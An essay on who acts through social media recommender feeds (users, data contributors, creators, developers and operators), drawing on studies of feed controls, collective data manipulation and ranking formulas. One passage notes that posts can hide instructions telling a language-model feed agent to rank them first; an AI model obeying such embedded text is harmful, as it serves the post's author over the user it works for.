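Chai and Railton speak of "agential profiles" instead of adding these up into a single score, so two systems may differ in kind without either being more of an agent. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost nothing beyond a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the dust level also has a low agential profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some agency, since each uses information and resources to get something done, unlike a speck of dust in a draught.

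A recommender system may have some of these capacities and lack others, so whether it is an agent doesn't need a single yes-or-no answer. But scoring high on them would not show that the system acts for itself. A driverless taxi scores high on several of the seven, yet the passenger chooses the destination. Chai and Railton say that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents, while the systems work out the steps. A system that is good at choosing steps can even give its user more control over the result.

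The seven capacities also don't settle who is responsible for what a system does. For the near term, Chai and Railton place responsibility with the producer or the user. They find this harder to maintain as systems become more autonomous, and imagine an accident with a self-driving car that had passed every safety test and whose human co-pilot had taken due care. They suggest that restricting such a system's freedom of action could at least teach it something, but admit that the agent to restrict can be hard to identify, because its program may run partly in the cloud and change with every update.

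### Agency as a relation

Timaite and Castelle, researchers at the University of Warwick, take a relational view of agency. They see it as a status that people give one another, and sometimes things, when dealing with them, and say it always involves accountability. They reject the idea of measuring how much agency a system has, quoting the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

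Timaite and Castelle borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent may have a right or duty to act and to give reasons. When Timaite and Castelle applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research, they found control and composition in all six, but only the definition by the researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi included any part of accountability.

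The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the vacuum cleaner. Chai and Railton look at what it can do, while Timaite and Castelle would ask whether anyone holds it answerable for a dirty floor. Part of this disagreement is over which sense of agency matters. The seven capacities mostly concern control and goals, while the relational view focuses on answerability. Timaite and Castelle have a practical reason for this focus. They worry that companies will call their products "agents" to shift blame for failures away from themselves.

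In *Beyond possessive agency*, the legal scholar Mbioh (2025) applies a different relational view to the feeds of YouTube and TikTok. Mbioh draws on the theorist Karen Barad's idea of "intra-action", in which the parties to a relationship take shape through it rather than existing beforehand. On this view, neither the user nor the system owns a feed's power to direct people, which arises between them.

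Suppose the woman whose pauses over beehive videos brought garden design into her feed becomes a keen gardener. Her pauses, the habits of strangers with similar tastes and the ranking were all necessary, so a search for a single author would miss part of the cause. Her new hobby can't be divided into a percentage from each, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part from its length and a part from its width.

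Mbioh goes further, arguing that platforms now predict engagement so well, perhaps with more than 90% accuracy, that the gap between prediction and behaviour is negligible. But high accuracy is weak evidence of control over users. If someone ignores 95 of every 100 posts, a model that always predicts "ignore" will be right 95% of the time without influencing anyone. The relational view doesn't depend on near-perfect prediction, though, since even a system that predicts poorly can shape its users while they shape it.

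Mbioh criticises British and European laws for treating platforms as tools and relying on users to protect themselves with filters and opt-outs. The criticism is fair in one of Mbioh's examples, where someone with depression is wondering whether to take prescribed medication and the feed could lead them either to sound medical advice or to groups that oppose psychiatry. But a court that wants the ranking changed has to order someone to change it, and if the agency belongs to nobody, there is no one to order. Mbioh admits to having no easy answers about how the law should change.

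Timaite and Castelle avoid this problem by making accountability part of agency, and point out that California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars. But people can hold the wrong party to account. If a whole town blamed the thermostat for a cold school, the thermostat still wouldn't owe anyone an explanation. To say why the town is wrong, we need facts that don't depend on whom it blames, such as who could have changed the setting and whose purpose it served.

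Two parties can produce a result together even when one can see or change more than the other. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, both move it, but the one walking backwards may not see where they are going. Similarly, a user's pause and a company's choice of weights may both be necessary for what appears in a feed, but only the company can change the weights.

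## Whether users act through the feed

Users decide which accounts to follow or mute, what to click and when to leave, and the feed does a search that they would otherwise have to do themselves. Without a feed, a man who wants to keep up with amateur astronomy might check twenty blogs, two forums and his local club's website every evening, and he would still miss a good photographer he had never heard of. With a feed, he opens one app. He can act through the feed without picking each post, just as a passenger can use a driverless taxi to get somewhere without picking each turn.

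The comparison with a taxi is weaker than it looks, because the passenger gives the driver an address and can see whether the taxi is heading there. A recommender system learns about a user mostly from his pauses and clicks, and he rarely means a click as an instruction. On X, even a reply that says "never show me this again" counts as engagement and may bring him more of the same. He also can't see what the system has inferred about him, and a company chose what his feed maximises.

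*Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* adopts the media scholar Nick Couldry's view that agency consists of reflective action, not "brute acts" of clicking, and concludes that people have only "pseudo" agency over such opaque systems. That standard is too strict, since people who flip a light switch without reflecting still act. Clicking is something the user does, but whether the resulting feed is also her doing depends on how much she controls it, whether its purpose is hers, and what she has authorised.

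### How far users can steer

Following an account seems to be the clearest instruction a user can give a feed. *Revealed*, an April 2026 analysis of five platforms by the British think tank IPPR, reports that only 18% of the top four posts in users' feeds came from people they knew. Another 35% came from influencers, public figures or recommendations, and 29% from advertisers and brands. Someone who joins to see her friends will therefore mostly see other posts. These figures don't measure how often platforms ignore a follow, though, because users may have followed many of those public figures on purpose.

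Buttons for rejecting posts work better than many users believe. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and copied viewing history from one account to another, so that they could compare how different behaviour changed the feeds of accounts with the same past. In one test, the accounts began with a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". That last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In a larger set of 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten.

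The researchers then had some accounts start watching videos on the topic again, while otherwise identical accounts kept rejecting them. They counted a relapse when the accounts that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than those that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
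| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A relapse in the feed is sometimes what the user wants. Someone who takes up cooking again will be glad to see cooking videos return. But a man who is trying to give up gambling may press the button for a week and then watch betting videos on one bad evening. If his feed fills with them again, the system has given his lapse more weight than his request. The automated accounts also pressed the button on every video they recognised as on topic, which most people would not do. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, a real user could get a smaller change and reasonably feel that the button had done nothing.

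An older audit of YouTube had a similar result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a topic, such as atheist criticism of religion, and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. No method changed the recommendations beside a video much, though watching the 40 videos had hardly changed those either.

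The same researchers surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed. TikTok hides its version behind the share menu or a long press. A driver who lets his car coast downhill is still guiding it, because he is watching the road and knows where the brake is. Users who have never heard of the button lack that kind of control over the feed, even if the button works well.

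### Clicks meant as instructions

Some users steer their feeds by changing how they behave. To find out how common this is, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people behaved over two five-minute sessions each. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between groups could come only from what the researchers had told each group.

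Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs than people who thought the study was about the general public's taste. They also skipped more songs within five seconds, apparently to give the algorithm more data.

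When the researchers asked participants about the apps they normally use, about 47% described doing something similar. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others browse in private mode or keep several accounts so that a friend's link won't affect their recommendations.

This is the best evidence that users sometimes act through a recommender system. The punk fan had a goal and a belief about how to reach it, and clicked because of both. But Cen and colleagues didn't test whether such tactics bring better recommendations, and a music player is simpler than a social feed. Most users also have to guess how the algorithm works. Someone on X who likes the posts she wants more of may be relying on a weak signal, since a like counts for little in X's formula.

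Strategic clicks can mislead the company too. Suppose a new ranking is worse than the old one, and users press "like" more often to correct it. The company sees likes go up and may keep the worse ranking.

### Whose purpose the feed serves

An astronomy enthusiast wants good photographs of the sky, and the company wants him to keep coming back. Much of the time, the same ranking serves both purposes. They conflict when something else would keep him on the feed longer, such as an argument about whether the Moon landings happened. If the feed then shows him the argument, it was showing him photographs only because they were the best way to keep him there. For political posts, Twitter users' own ratings suggest that the two purposes do conflict.

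Savolainen (2023), in *Who is the algorithm?*, argues that users help to shape algorithms but have little control over how their behaviour becomes data or what the system optimises it for. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, trace this lack of control to the way companies develop recommender systems. Designers usually propose a change and test it on users, whose behaviour decides whether it passes. Users can therefore help to choose between two rankings by clicking, but they can't object that clicks are the wrong thing to count.

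Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and other affected people to help set the goals and judge the results. The feed's purpose could then belong partly to its users as a group. But on a platform with a billion users, one person would have only about as much control over that purpose as one voter has over a national election.

### What a preference or a default authorises

More Americans say they prefer chronological feeds (46%) than algorithmic ones (26%), according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the poll in August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It is equally possible that people who already like algorithmic feeds spend more time on them. Sky TG24 also reports that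 the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, so part of the gap may be a difference between older and younger people. A single poll can't separate these explanations.

The answer also depends on whether one counts people or hours. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of all users and account for three-fifths of the time spent. Chronological feeds trail by 6 points in this group and lead by 20 points overall, so they must lead by 26.5 points among everyone else (0.8 × 26.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 20). Weighting users by hours reduces the overall lead to 7 points (0.4 × 26.5 − 0.6 × 6 = 7). A company that judges by time spent will therefore see much less demand for chronological feeds than a pollster who counts each person equally.

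Meta and other companies reply that people claim to want a feed without an algorithm and then use it less, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. They do use it less, but that doesn't show they were wrong about what they wanted, because someone who wants to spend less time scrolling might prefer a chronological feed precisely because they use it less.

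People can prefer a kind of feed without authorising what it does. Most people on an algorithmic feed never chose it, but stayed with the platform's default. Staying can amount to consent if they know about the alternative, can switch easily, and can rely on the platform to keep their setting. Otherwise, it shows little more than that they kept using the app.

A user who deliberately chooses a feed authorises more of what it does, but not everything. A woman who picks the algorithmic feed because it is livelier accepts that it will sometimes show her things she dislikes, but she hasn't agreed to a secret boost for the owner's favourite candidate. Her choice also becomes outdated when the platform changes its algorithm. X, for example, has since replaced the ranking system that users chose in 2023.

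Australia's government plans to make algorithmic feeds something users must opt into. Hutchinson thinks other countries may treat the plan as a trial. With an opt-in, more of the people on algorithmic feeds would have asked for one. Being on the chronological feed still wouldn't show that a user had chosen it, because anyone who ignored the question would get that feed by default. And if the platforms ask with a pop-up that covers the screen, many users will tap whichever button closes it.

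The user of an ordinary engagement-ranked feed is much like a buyer being shown around by the seller's agent. She can exclude whole topics if she knows how, but the ranking still serves someone else's interests. She acts when she follows, mutes or rejects, and she is responsible for those choices, but most of what the feed then shows her is not her doing.

### Feeds from independent providers

One way to change this is to let someone other than the platform do the ranking, an approach called "middleware". Bluesky, which had more than 45 million users by September 2026, is its first large test. Anyone can build and publish a custom feed, which other users can add to their app. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports more than 100,000 of these feeds, on subjects from gardening to board games. Most work by matching keywords.

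A woman who adds a keyword feed about gardening comes close to acting through it in the full sense, because she can understand its rule, wants what it collects, and can drop it for another. But the rule is crude. It will miss a good post about roses that contains none of the keywords, and it won't learn that she grows everything on a balcony.

Better feeds are hard to build. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who develop tools for making them. The makers lack the detailed data on users' behaviour that Bluesky has, get little feedback, and often don't have the skills to use either. They are unpaid hobbyists, and some pay for servers themselves. Feeds made independently of the platform can also depend on another provider. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that a single outside service, SkyFeed, hosted about 86% of all custom feeds in 2024. Running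 a popular feed is also an efficient way to gain followers, according to the same study, so independent providers may have their own purposes.

Early uptake of custom feeds was low. *Bluesky* (2024) counted 139,000 people who had liked at least one, out of 5 million users, or just under 3%. This understates use, because people can pin a feed without liking it, and pins are private. The figure is also two years old. The number of feeds has more than doubled since, but that doesn't show how many people read them.

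### Lists of interests and instructions in plain words

A platform can also let users see and correct the interests it has inferred. In December 2025 Instagram announced "Your Algorithm", an editable list of the topics it infers a person wants to see in Reels, its short-video feed. Editing the list gives the system a real instruction but doesn't change its objective. If the astronomy enthusiast deletes "football" and adds "telescopes", the system can still pick whichever telescope videos will keep him watching longest.

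A list of topics also can't express everything people want. Participants in the small study *PILOT* (2025) tried several sets of controls, none of which let them specify the make-up of the feed as a whole. Some didn't want complete control. One participant liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me". This is a sensible request, and a user who makes it has authorised the unexpected posts she sees as a result.

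Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose improving public life online by replacing the platform's recommender with a language-model agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. A user might ask for her friends' photos, news about local schools, and nothing about dieting. The agent would record this in a profile that she could read and correct. It would then gather posts from several platforms and the wider web, and rank them by comparing them with the profile and with what she had recently seen. She could ask why a post was included and overrule the choice.

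Such an agent would answer much of the case against saying that users act through the feed. A request in words is clearly meant as an instruction, and a written profile is easier to inspect than a list of 256 numbers. Whether users could trust the agent's explanations is less certain, because a language model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer, as Lazar and colleagues acknowledge.

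A practical objection is that few people would use controls over their feeds. Lazar's team says that only a small minority use the ones platforms already offer, and admits that there is no easy way to give people more say without giving them more work. When *PILOT* offered ten participants a full set of controls, nine used the buttons on individual posts and only four wrote a request in words. The rest had already got what they wanted with the other controls.

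Low use is partly a result of design, though. In the YouTube survey, 83% of those who knew about the "Not interested" button had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or nearly half of all respondents. People will use a control that they can find and that takes only a second. *Compass* (2026) aims to keep the effort that small by leaving the platform's recommender in place and letting users adjust it as they browse. But if a user never writes a request, the agent has to infer what she wants from her behaviour, and she gets something like the feed she had before.

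The other objection is that an agent can follow every instruction and still serve the company that built it. Suppose 300 posts fit the woman's request and she has time for 30. An agent tuned to keep her in the app could choose the 30 most gripping, all of which would fit her request. She would be like a house buyer whose agent secretly takes money from the seller. Lazar's team expects agents built only inside the big platforms to inherit the platforms' incentives, so it wants people to be able to run agents from other sources, eventually on their own devices.

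Platforms can restrict an outside agent's access to posts, and a post can contain hidden instructions to rank it first. The agent's profile of the user would also be valuable to a thief. But the user could at least give the same request to two agents from different companies and compare the results, which she can't do with a platform's own feed.

Bluesky is testing an AI-assisted tool for building feeds, separate from its main app. Because Bluesky makes the tool, here too a user may ask whether it serves her or the platform. She could answer much of that question by reading the rule the tool writes for her, if Bluesky lets her see it and take it elsewhere.

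## Whether the people who supply posts and data act through the feed

A feed needs posts to show and recorded reactions to learn who will respond to them. Most people on social media supply both. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi distinguish the users who receive recommendations from the providers whose items the system recommends, and add that one person can be both, as nearly everyone on a dating site is. Even someone who never posts contributes data, because the system learns from what she scrolls past.

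### How one person's like changes another person's feed

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from other people's reactions, giving more weight to people whose past reactions are similar to that person's. Suppose a platform has three users and four posts, and counts a like as +1 and scrolling past as −1.

| | Bread | Beehives | Garden | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | not seen | not seen |
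| Ben | +1 | not seen | +1 | −1 |
| Chloe | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

To choose Ana's next post, the system first works out how much each of the others agrees with her. For each post both people have seen, it multiplies their two reactions, then it adds up the results. Ben's agreement with Ana is 1, because the bread post is the only one they have both seen and they both liked it. Chloe's is 0, because she agreed with Ana about the bread and disagreed about the beehives.

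The system then scores each post Ana hasn't seen. It multiplies Ben's reaction by his agreement with Ana, does the same for Chloe, and adds the two. If Chloe had liked the beehives, her agreement with Ana would have been 2 instead of 0, and the order of the two posts would have changed:

| Post | Score if Chloe scrolls past the beehives | Score if Chloe likes the beehives |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | (1 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 1 | (1 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −1 |
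| Football | (1 × −1) + (0 × 1) = −1 | (1 × −1) + (2 × 1) = 1 |

So Ana sees football because a stranger liked a post about bees.

On a real platform, Chloe's like would matter far less. With a thousand users identical to Ben, the garden post would score 1,000 without her like and 998 with it, and Ana would see it either way. Large platforms now learn vectors instead of comparing rows in a table, but those vectors also come from what many strangers did.

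### Whether Chloe acted on Ana's feed

Chloe changed Ana's feed without meaning to, just as the woman who turned on a light alerted a burglar. But Chloe didn't act through the feed. Even if she had wanted Ana to see football, she would have had no reason to think that liking a post about bees would help. The ranking also serves no purpose of hers. She accepted the platform's terms, which let the company use her data, but it would be unfair to ask her to justify what Ana saw.

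The obstacle is the lack of a shared aim, not the small size of her influence. A single voter has little influence too, but people who vote for the same candidate are trying to bring about a result together. The thousands of people whose likes shape Ana's feed share no such aim, just as the crowd around the burst water main wasn't trying to block the road.

### How a small group can move a model

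Some users do coordinate. According to *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023), they share harmful posts as screenshots so that the algorithm won't promote the originals. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a news story about Taylor Swift fans who swapped tips for making her old *Fearless* album disappear when she released a new recording of it.

Hardt and colleagues worked out how large such a group has to be. In their model, a company trains an algorithm on data from a population, and a fraction α of the population agrees to change its data according to a plan. For example, video makers could add an invisible watermark that hardly anyone else uses and get their marked videos labelled "high quality" in the training data. They succeed if the algorithm then gives that label to other videos with the watermark.

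If the company's algorithm always picks the likeliest label, the group's chance of success is at least:

1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of everyone else's videos that already carry the watermark. Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much less likely the label "high quality" is for those videos than their most likely label. Suppose one in 1,000 of the other videos has the watermark and none of those counts as high quality, so Δ is 1. A group that makes 1% of all videos will succeed at least 90% of the time, because its marked videos outnumber everyone else's marked videos by about ten to one. If the group makes only 0.1%, the two numbers are about equal and the formula guarantees almost nothing. A tiny group can therefore succeed if it chooses a signal that few other videos carry.

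To test the theory, the researchers used almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and trained a language model to tag them with IT skills. Group members put an unusual dash after every 20 words and changed the skill label on their résumés. The model learned to give that label to résumés with the dash even when the group supplied fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or under 0.5%.

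Members who could change only their text had a harder time. They needed to be about 10% of the people who already had the target label, which was between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, and they still couldn't reliably make that label the model's top prediction. People who post on social media are closer to this second group, because they write their posts but other people supply most of the reactions.

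### Sixty playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) took a model that the music service Deezer had used to suggest songs for playlists and trained it on playlists made by Spotify users. In the experiment, a group of fans each added the same new song to one playlist.

A small group did best by putting the song straight after the rarest song in the playlist. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, and nearly half the songs in the data appeared only once, so one fan could supply most of the evidence about what should follow a rare song. After a hit, the new song would have had to compete with all the songs other people had put there.

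When the group used about 200 of the million playlists, or 0.02%, this method gave the song a share of recommendations 22.8 times as large as the group's share of playlists. The model recommended the song for about one in 220 test playlists. When the same number of fans put the song in random places, it got no recommendations. The researchers found that even 60 playlists could have a large effect. At best, the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data.

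Other musicians lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a song that suited the listener, and no particular artist bore most of the losses. But the researchers tested the method on stored playlists, whereas a real streaming company could notice such a campaign and change its model. A star could also use the method to become more famous, and so could one person who owned hundreds of playlists.

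Fans who succeed come much closer than Chloe to acting through the system, because they agree on a result and bring it about by a method they have reason to expect will work. But they still don't set the recommender's objective, which is to predict what listeners will add or play next. Suppose the people of a village all take the same bus every morning until the company's planning software adds a stop. The new stop is their doing, but the software still plans the other routes for the company.

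Users' protests can help the company they are aimed at. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who give high ratings to posts they think a platform is suppressing. Those ratings can improve recommendations for the minority who like such posts, but they also give a platform that maximizes engagement more of it than honest ratings would.

It is also hard to get people to take part, because a fan benefits from a campaign whether or not she joins it. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to her, joining takes time and trouble worth 0.1, and she would get 80% of the benefit without joining. In Hardt and colleagues' model, she should join only once the group's success exceeds 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Below that point, each fan does better by leaving the work to others, unless someone rewards the first members or they enjoy taking part. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*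 (2025) finds that a group's size matters a great deal when there are rival campaigns.

### Data strikes and consent

People can also withhold their data. *Data Leverage* (2020) calls this a data strike, which can include using a service less, turning on privacy tools and deleting old data. These actions require little coordination. But deleting a like doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the effect depends partly on whether the law makes companies retrain or delete their models.

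A strike is also a poor way to train a recommender to show different posts. If the users who dislike insulting posts all leave, the system will learn from those who remain and may show more insults. A strike works better as a threat to the company's income, with a demand attached.

These tactics are necessary partly because contributors have so little say in the first place. Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), in *Data Agency Theory*, define data agency as a person's capacity to shape what happens with the data they create. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

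1. Consent procedures, such as terms of service, determine how much data agency people have, and they do this for whole groups at once.
2. Following the philosopher Iris Young, justice means ending the oppression of groups by the routines of institutions, and groups should be able to take part in decisions that affect them.
3. Therefore, consent procedures are a matter of justice, and they should give people enough data agency to minimise their oppression by those who collect the data.

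Ajmani and colleagues give the example of Crisis Text Line, an American text-message suicide hotline that used its conversations with texters to train a customer service chatbot for a profit-making spin-off. The hotline defended this by saying that texters had consented, because its long terms of service allowed business uses of their data. Few people in a crisis would have read those terms, and nobody could have negotiated them.

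The first premise is hard to dispute for social media, where users must accept the terms or stay away. The second is more open to doubt. Data contributors include billionaires and heads of government, who do not seem oppressed. Airlines also offer every passenger the same contract, and few people consider that alone unjust. The charge is stronger where leaving is hard, as it is for a student who would miss her friends' plans, or where the data are as sensitive as a conversation with a hotline.

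The table of three users supports the emphasis on groups. Even if Ana had complete control over her own data, Chloe's likes would still help decide what Ana saw. A right to delete one's own data gives a person little control over a system that predicts her preferences from other people's behaviour. Contributors would need a way to decide together what the system may learn from and what it should aim for.

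### Whether ranking changes what people post

A person who posts has a better claim to act through the feed than one who only reacts, because she chooses the words and usually wants people to read them. But if she uses the response to decide what to write next, the feed also influences her.

In 2021, William Brady (who later led the Bluesky experiment) and colleagues reported that Twitter users who got more likes and reposts when they expressed outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. An earlier study by Brady and colleagues, summarised in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, found that moral and emotional language helped political messages spread, mainly among people with similar politics. Likes would reward outrage in a chronological feed too, but ranking by engagement can add to the reward by showing the post to more people.

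The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in what people posted, but it altered only what they read. Their posts still reached others through those readers' feeds, so the experiment didn't test what happens when ranking gives outrage a larger audience.

What people read can also affect how they write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. The users' own posts became less toxic, but they also spent less time on the three platforms, which gives companies a reason not to hide toxic posts.

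In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, the communication researcher David Clementson (2026) argues that ranking changes the supply of posts for everyone by rewarding some messages and teaching people what spreads. It can therefore do serious damage even if a few months of it hardly change any reader's beliefs. Munger goes further on the blog *Never Met a Science* and calls the effect of audience feedback on people who produce content "by far the largest effect" of social media, though experiments on individual readers would miss it.

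The supply of posts can change even if no creator changes what they post. Suppose 10 of 100 creators post insults and the other 90 post recipes. Because insults rank well, only 10% of the insulters quit each year, compared with 30% of the cooks. After three years, about 7 insulters and 31 cooks remain, and the insulters' share has risen from 10% to 19%.

Clementson and Munger mostly offer arguments rather than measurements, and evidence from American politicians is mixed. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, but candidates mostly discussed the issues voters cared about most. Candidates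 who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

Part of the explanation is that the extra engagement shrank as candidates discussed divisive subjects more. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates feel bound to represent their voters, who can vote them out. Someone who makes a living from videos has no voters to answer to. The study also looks at which subjects candidates chose, so it could have missed candidates becoming angrier about the same subjects.

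Anger does seem to attract engagement on social media. Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* describes research by the political scientist Michael Kistner and colleagues on millions of messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2022. Attacks on opponents drew disproportionate engagement. But members' language grew more partisan in email newsletters as well as on Twitter and Facebook. Feed algorithms don't rank newsletters, so either something else was making politicians more partisan, or they carried habits from social media into their emails.

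### Creators who change political opinions

Professional creators have more reason than politicians to care about reach. Most of their income comes from sponsors, who pay for an audience, and some comes from a share of advertising revenue. YouTube, for example, gives qualifying creators 55% of the revenue from advertisements on their ordinary videos.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on what creators can do with that audience. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and asked each person in the treatment groups to follow five recommended creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. One group got progressive creators who posted mostly about politics, another got progressive creators who posted mostly about subjects such as food and fashion, and a third got creators who avoided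 politics. The researchers offered some participants $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz on the creators' non-political material, to make sure they watched.

People with the quiz payments watched about 11 to 15 videos by each creator. Around the election, the policy views of people following either kind of progressive creator were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people following non-political creators. Part of this gap came from the non-political group becoming more conservative, perhaps because its members were spending more time on platforms where right-leaning posts were doing well. But the progressive creators also raised donations to liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points, relative to donations by people who had received no recommendations. They had no detectable effect on whether people voted.

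The mostly apolitical creators achieved this with far fewer political videos, about 23 each (20% of 118), compared with 148 (77% of 192) for the political creators. Chmel and colleagues think trust explains much of the difference, because participants rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. For example, a viewer who has followed someone's recipes for months may listen when she mentions the cost of health care.

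It is less clear whose message the viewers heard. The Better Internet Initiative programme had paid the apolitical creators to make about ten policy videos each, and it had supplied information and checked the facts. The creators chose among its issues and spoke intentionally, in their own voices. But the programme also had a purpose and used them to spread its message, much as a company uses a spokesperson. Some of the programme's managers helped to design the study, although only the academics handled the data.

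The experiment also provides little evidence about how widely a feed would have distributed the videos, because many participants watched them because the researchers paid them to, not because a platform's ranking put the videos in their feeds. It shows that creators can influence people who see them regularly, but not how often the algorithm would show them to people.

### Speaking through the feed or saying what ranks

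Creators may speak through the feed as an author speaks through a publisher, or the feed may train them to say whatever ranks well. Adapting to an audience doesn't by itself show that the feed is training them, since every good speaker adapts. A teacher who opens a lesson with a joke to wake the class up is still teaching the lesson she planned.

One way to tell whether creators act through the feed is to ask what they would still say if the ranking stopped rewarding it. Suppose a climate campaigner opens her videos with her cat because people then keep watching. If the cat stopped helping, she would leave it out and keep campaigning, so she is using the feed for her own purpose. Another campaigner finds that insulting oil executives gets more views than explaining heat pumps, and after a year she posts only insults. If she does this because she decided that anger wins more support for climate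 policy, she is also pursuing her own purpose. But if she no longer cares about the policy and posts whatever gets views, the ranking's objective has largely replaced her purpose.

The campaigner who wrote the insults remains responsible for them in either case, because she could have written something else. But neither campaigner controls where her posts go. A nurse may write a dark joke for colleagues and find that the system has recommended it to patients. She chose to post the joke, and perhaps accepted some risk that strangers would read it by posting it publicly, but she didn't choose to show it to patients.

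The first reading better fits the evidence on which subjects candidates choose, and the second better fits the evidence on how outrage spreads among ordinary users. For professional creators, the best test would be to change how a platform ranks some of their posts for a year and see whether they change what they say, but only a platform could easily run it.

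## Whether developers and platform operators act through the feed

Only people inside a social media company can change how it ranks posts, and they don't all have the same power over the feed. Developers design, train and maintain the recommender system. The platform operator, meaning the company and its owners and executives, decides what the system is for. One person can have both roles, as when a founder writes code.

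### Who decides what

Mbioh reproduces a simplified version of the formula TikTok used to score videos, which the *New York Times* reported in 2021:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

TikTok's formula works like X's. E is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value, or weight, that TikTok puts on a reaction. Developers are mainly responsible for the predictions, since they choose the data, the features, the kind of model and the tests it has to pass. Operators are responsible for the values. They also decide on exceptions, such as whose posts get special treatment, and whether to keep a ranking after learning that it does harm.

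According to Mbioh, training also fine-tunes the values. A company can run experiments to find the values that keep people watching longest, but people at the company still have to choose longer watching as the goal.

A developer and an operator can make the same change to a feed for different reasons. In the comparison of posts A and B, X's August 2026 weights put B ahead by 0.16 to 0.075, mostly because B was more likely to draw a reply. If an engineer finds that B's chance of a reply is 1%, not 3%, and corrects the forecast, B's score falls to 0.06 and A moves ahead. An executive who decides that replies are worth less could get the same order by cutting the reply weight from 5 to 1, which would make the scores 0.055 for A and 0.04 for B.

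The division between developers and platform operators is less clear in practice. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a change can start with a marketing plan, a contract or a new regulation, as well as with designers' own ideas. Designers judge a change by goals that come partly from their own team and partly from the company's business units.

Developers also limit what operators can choose. If nobody has trained a model to predict whether people will regret watching a video, executives can't give regret a weight in the ranking.

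### How far an engineer shares in the act

Suppose a video app's managers ask an engineer to make the average session longer. She builds a model that predicts when a viewer is about to leave. The app uses it to show something gripping at that moment, and sessions get 2% longer.

The developer had some control over the longer sessions, since she could have built a different model. But a manager approved the launch, and a colleague could probably have built a similar model. Longer sessions are the company's goal, which she may share or just accept as part of her job. Users who want the change justified should ask the company, because she had no authority to launch it.

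Still, she did more than an assistant who types up a manager's words, because she worked out how to reach the goal. She is more like an estate agent acting for a seller, and the company acts through her as well as through the software.

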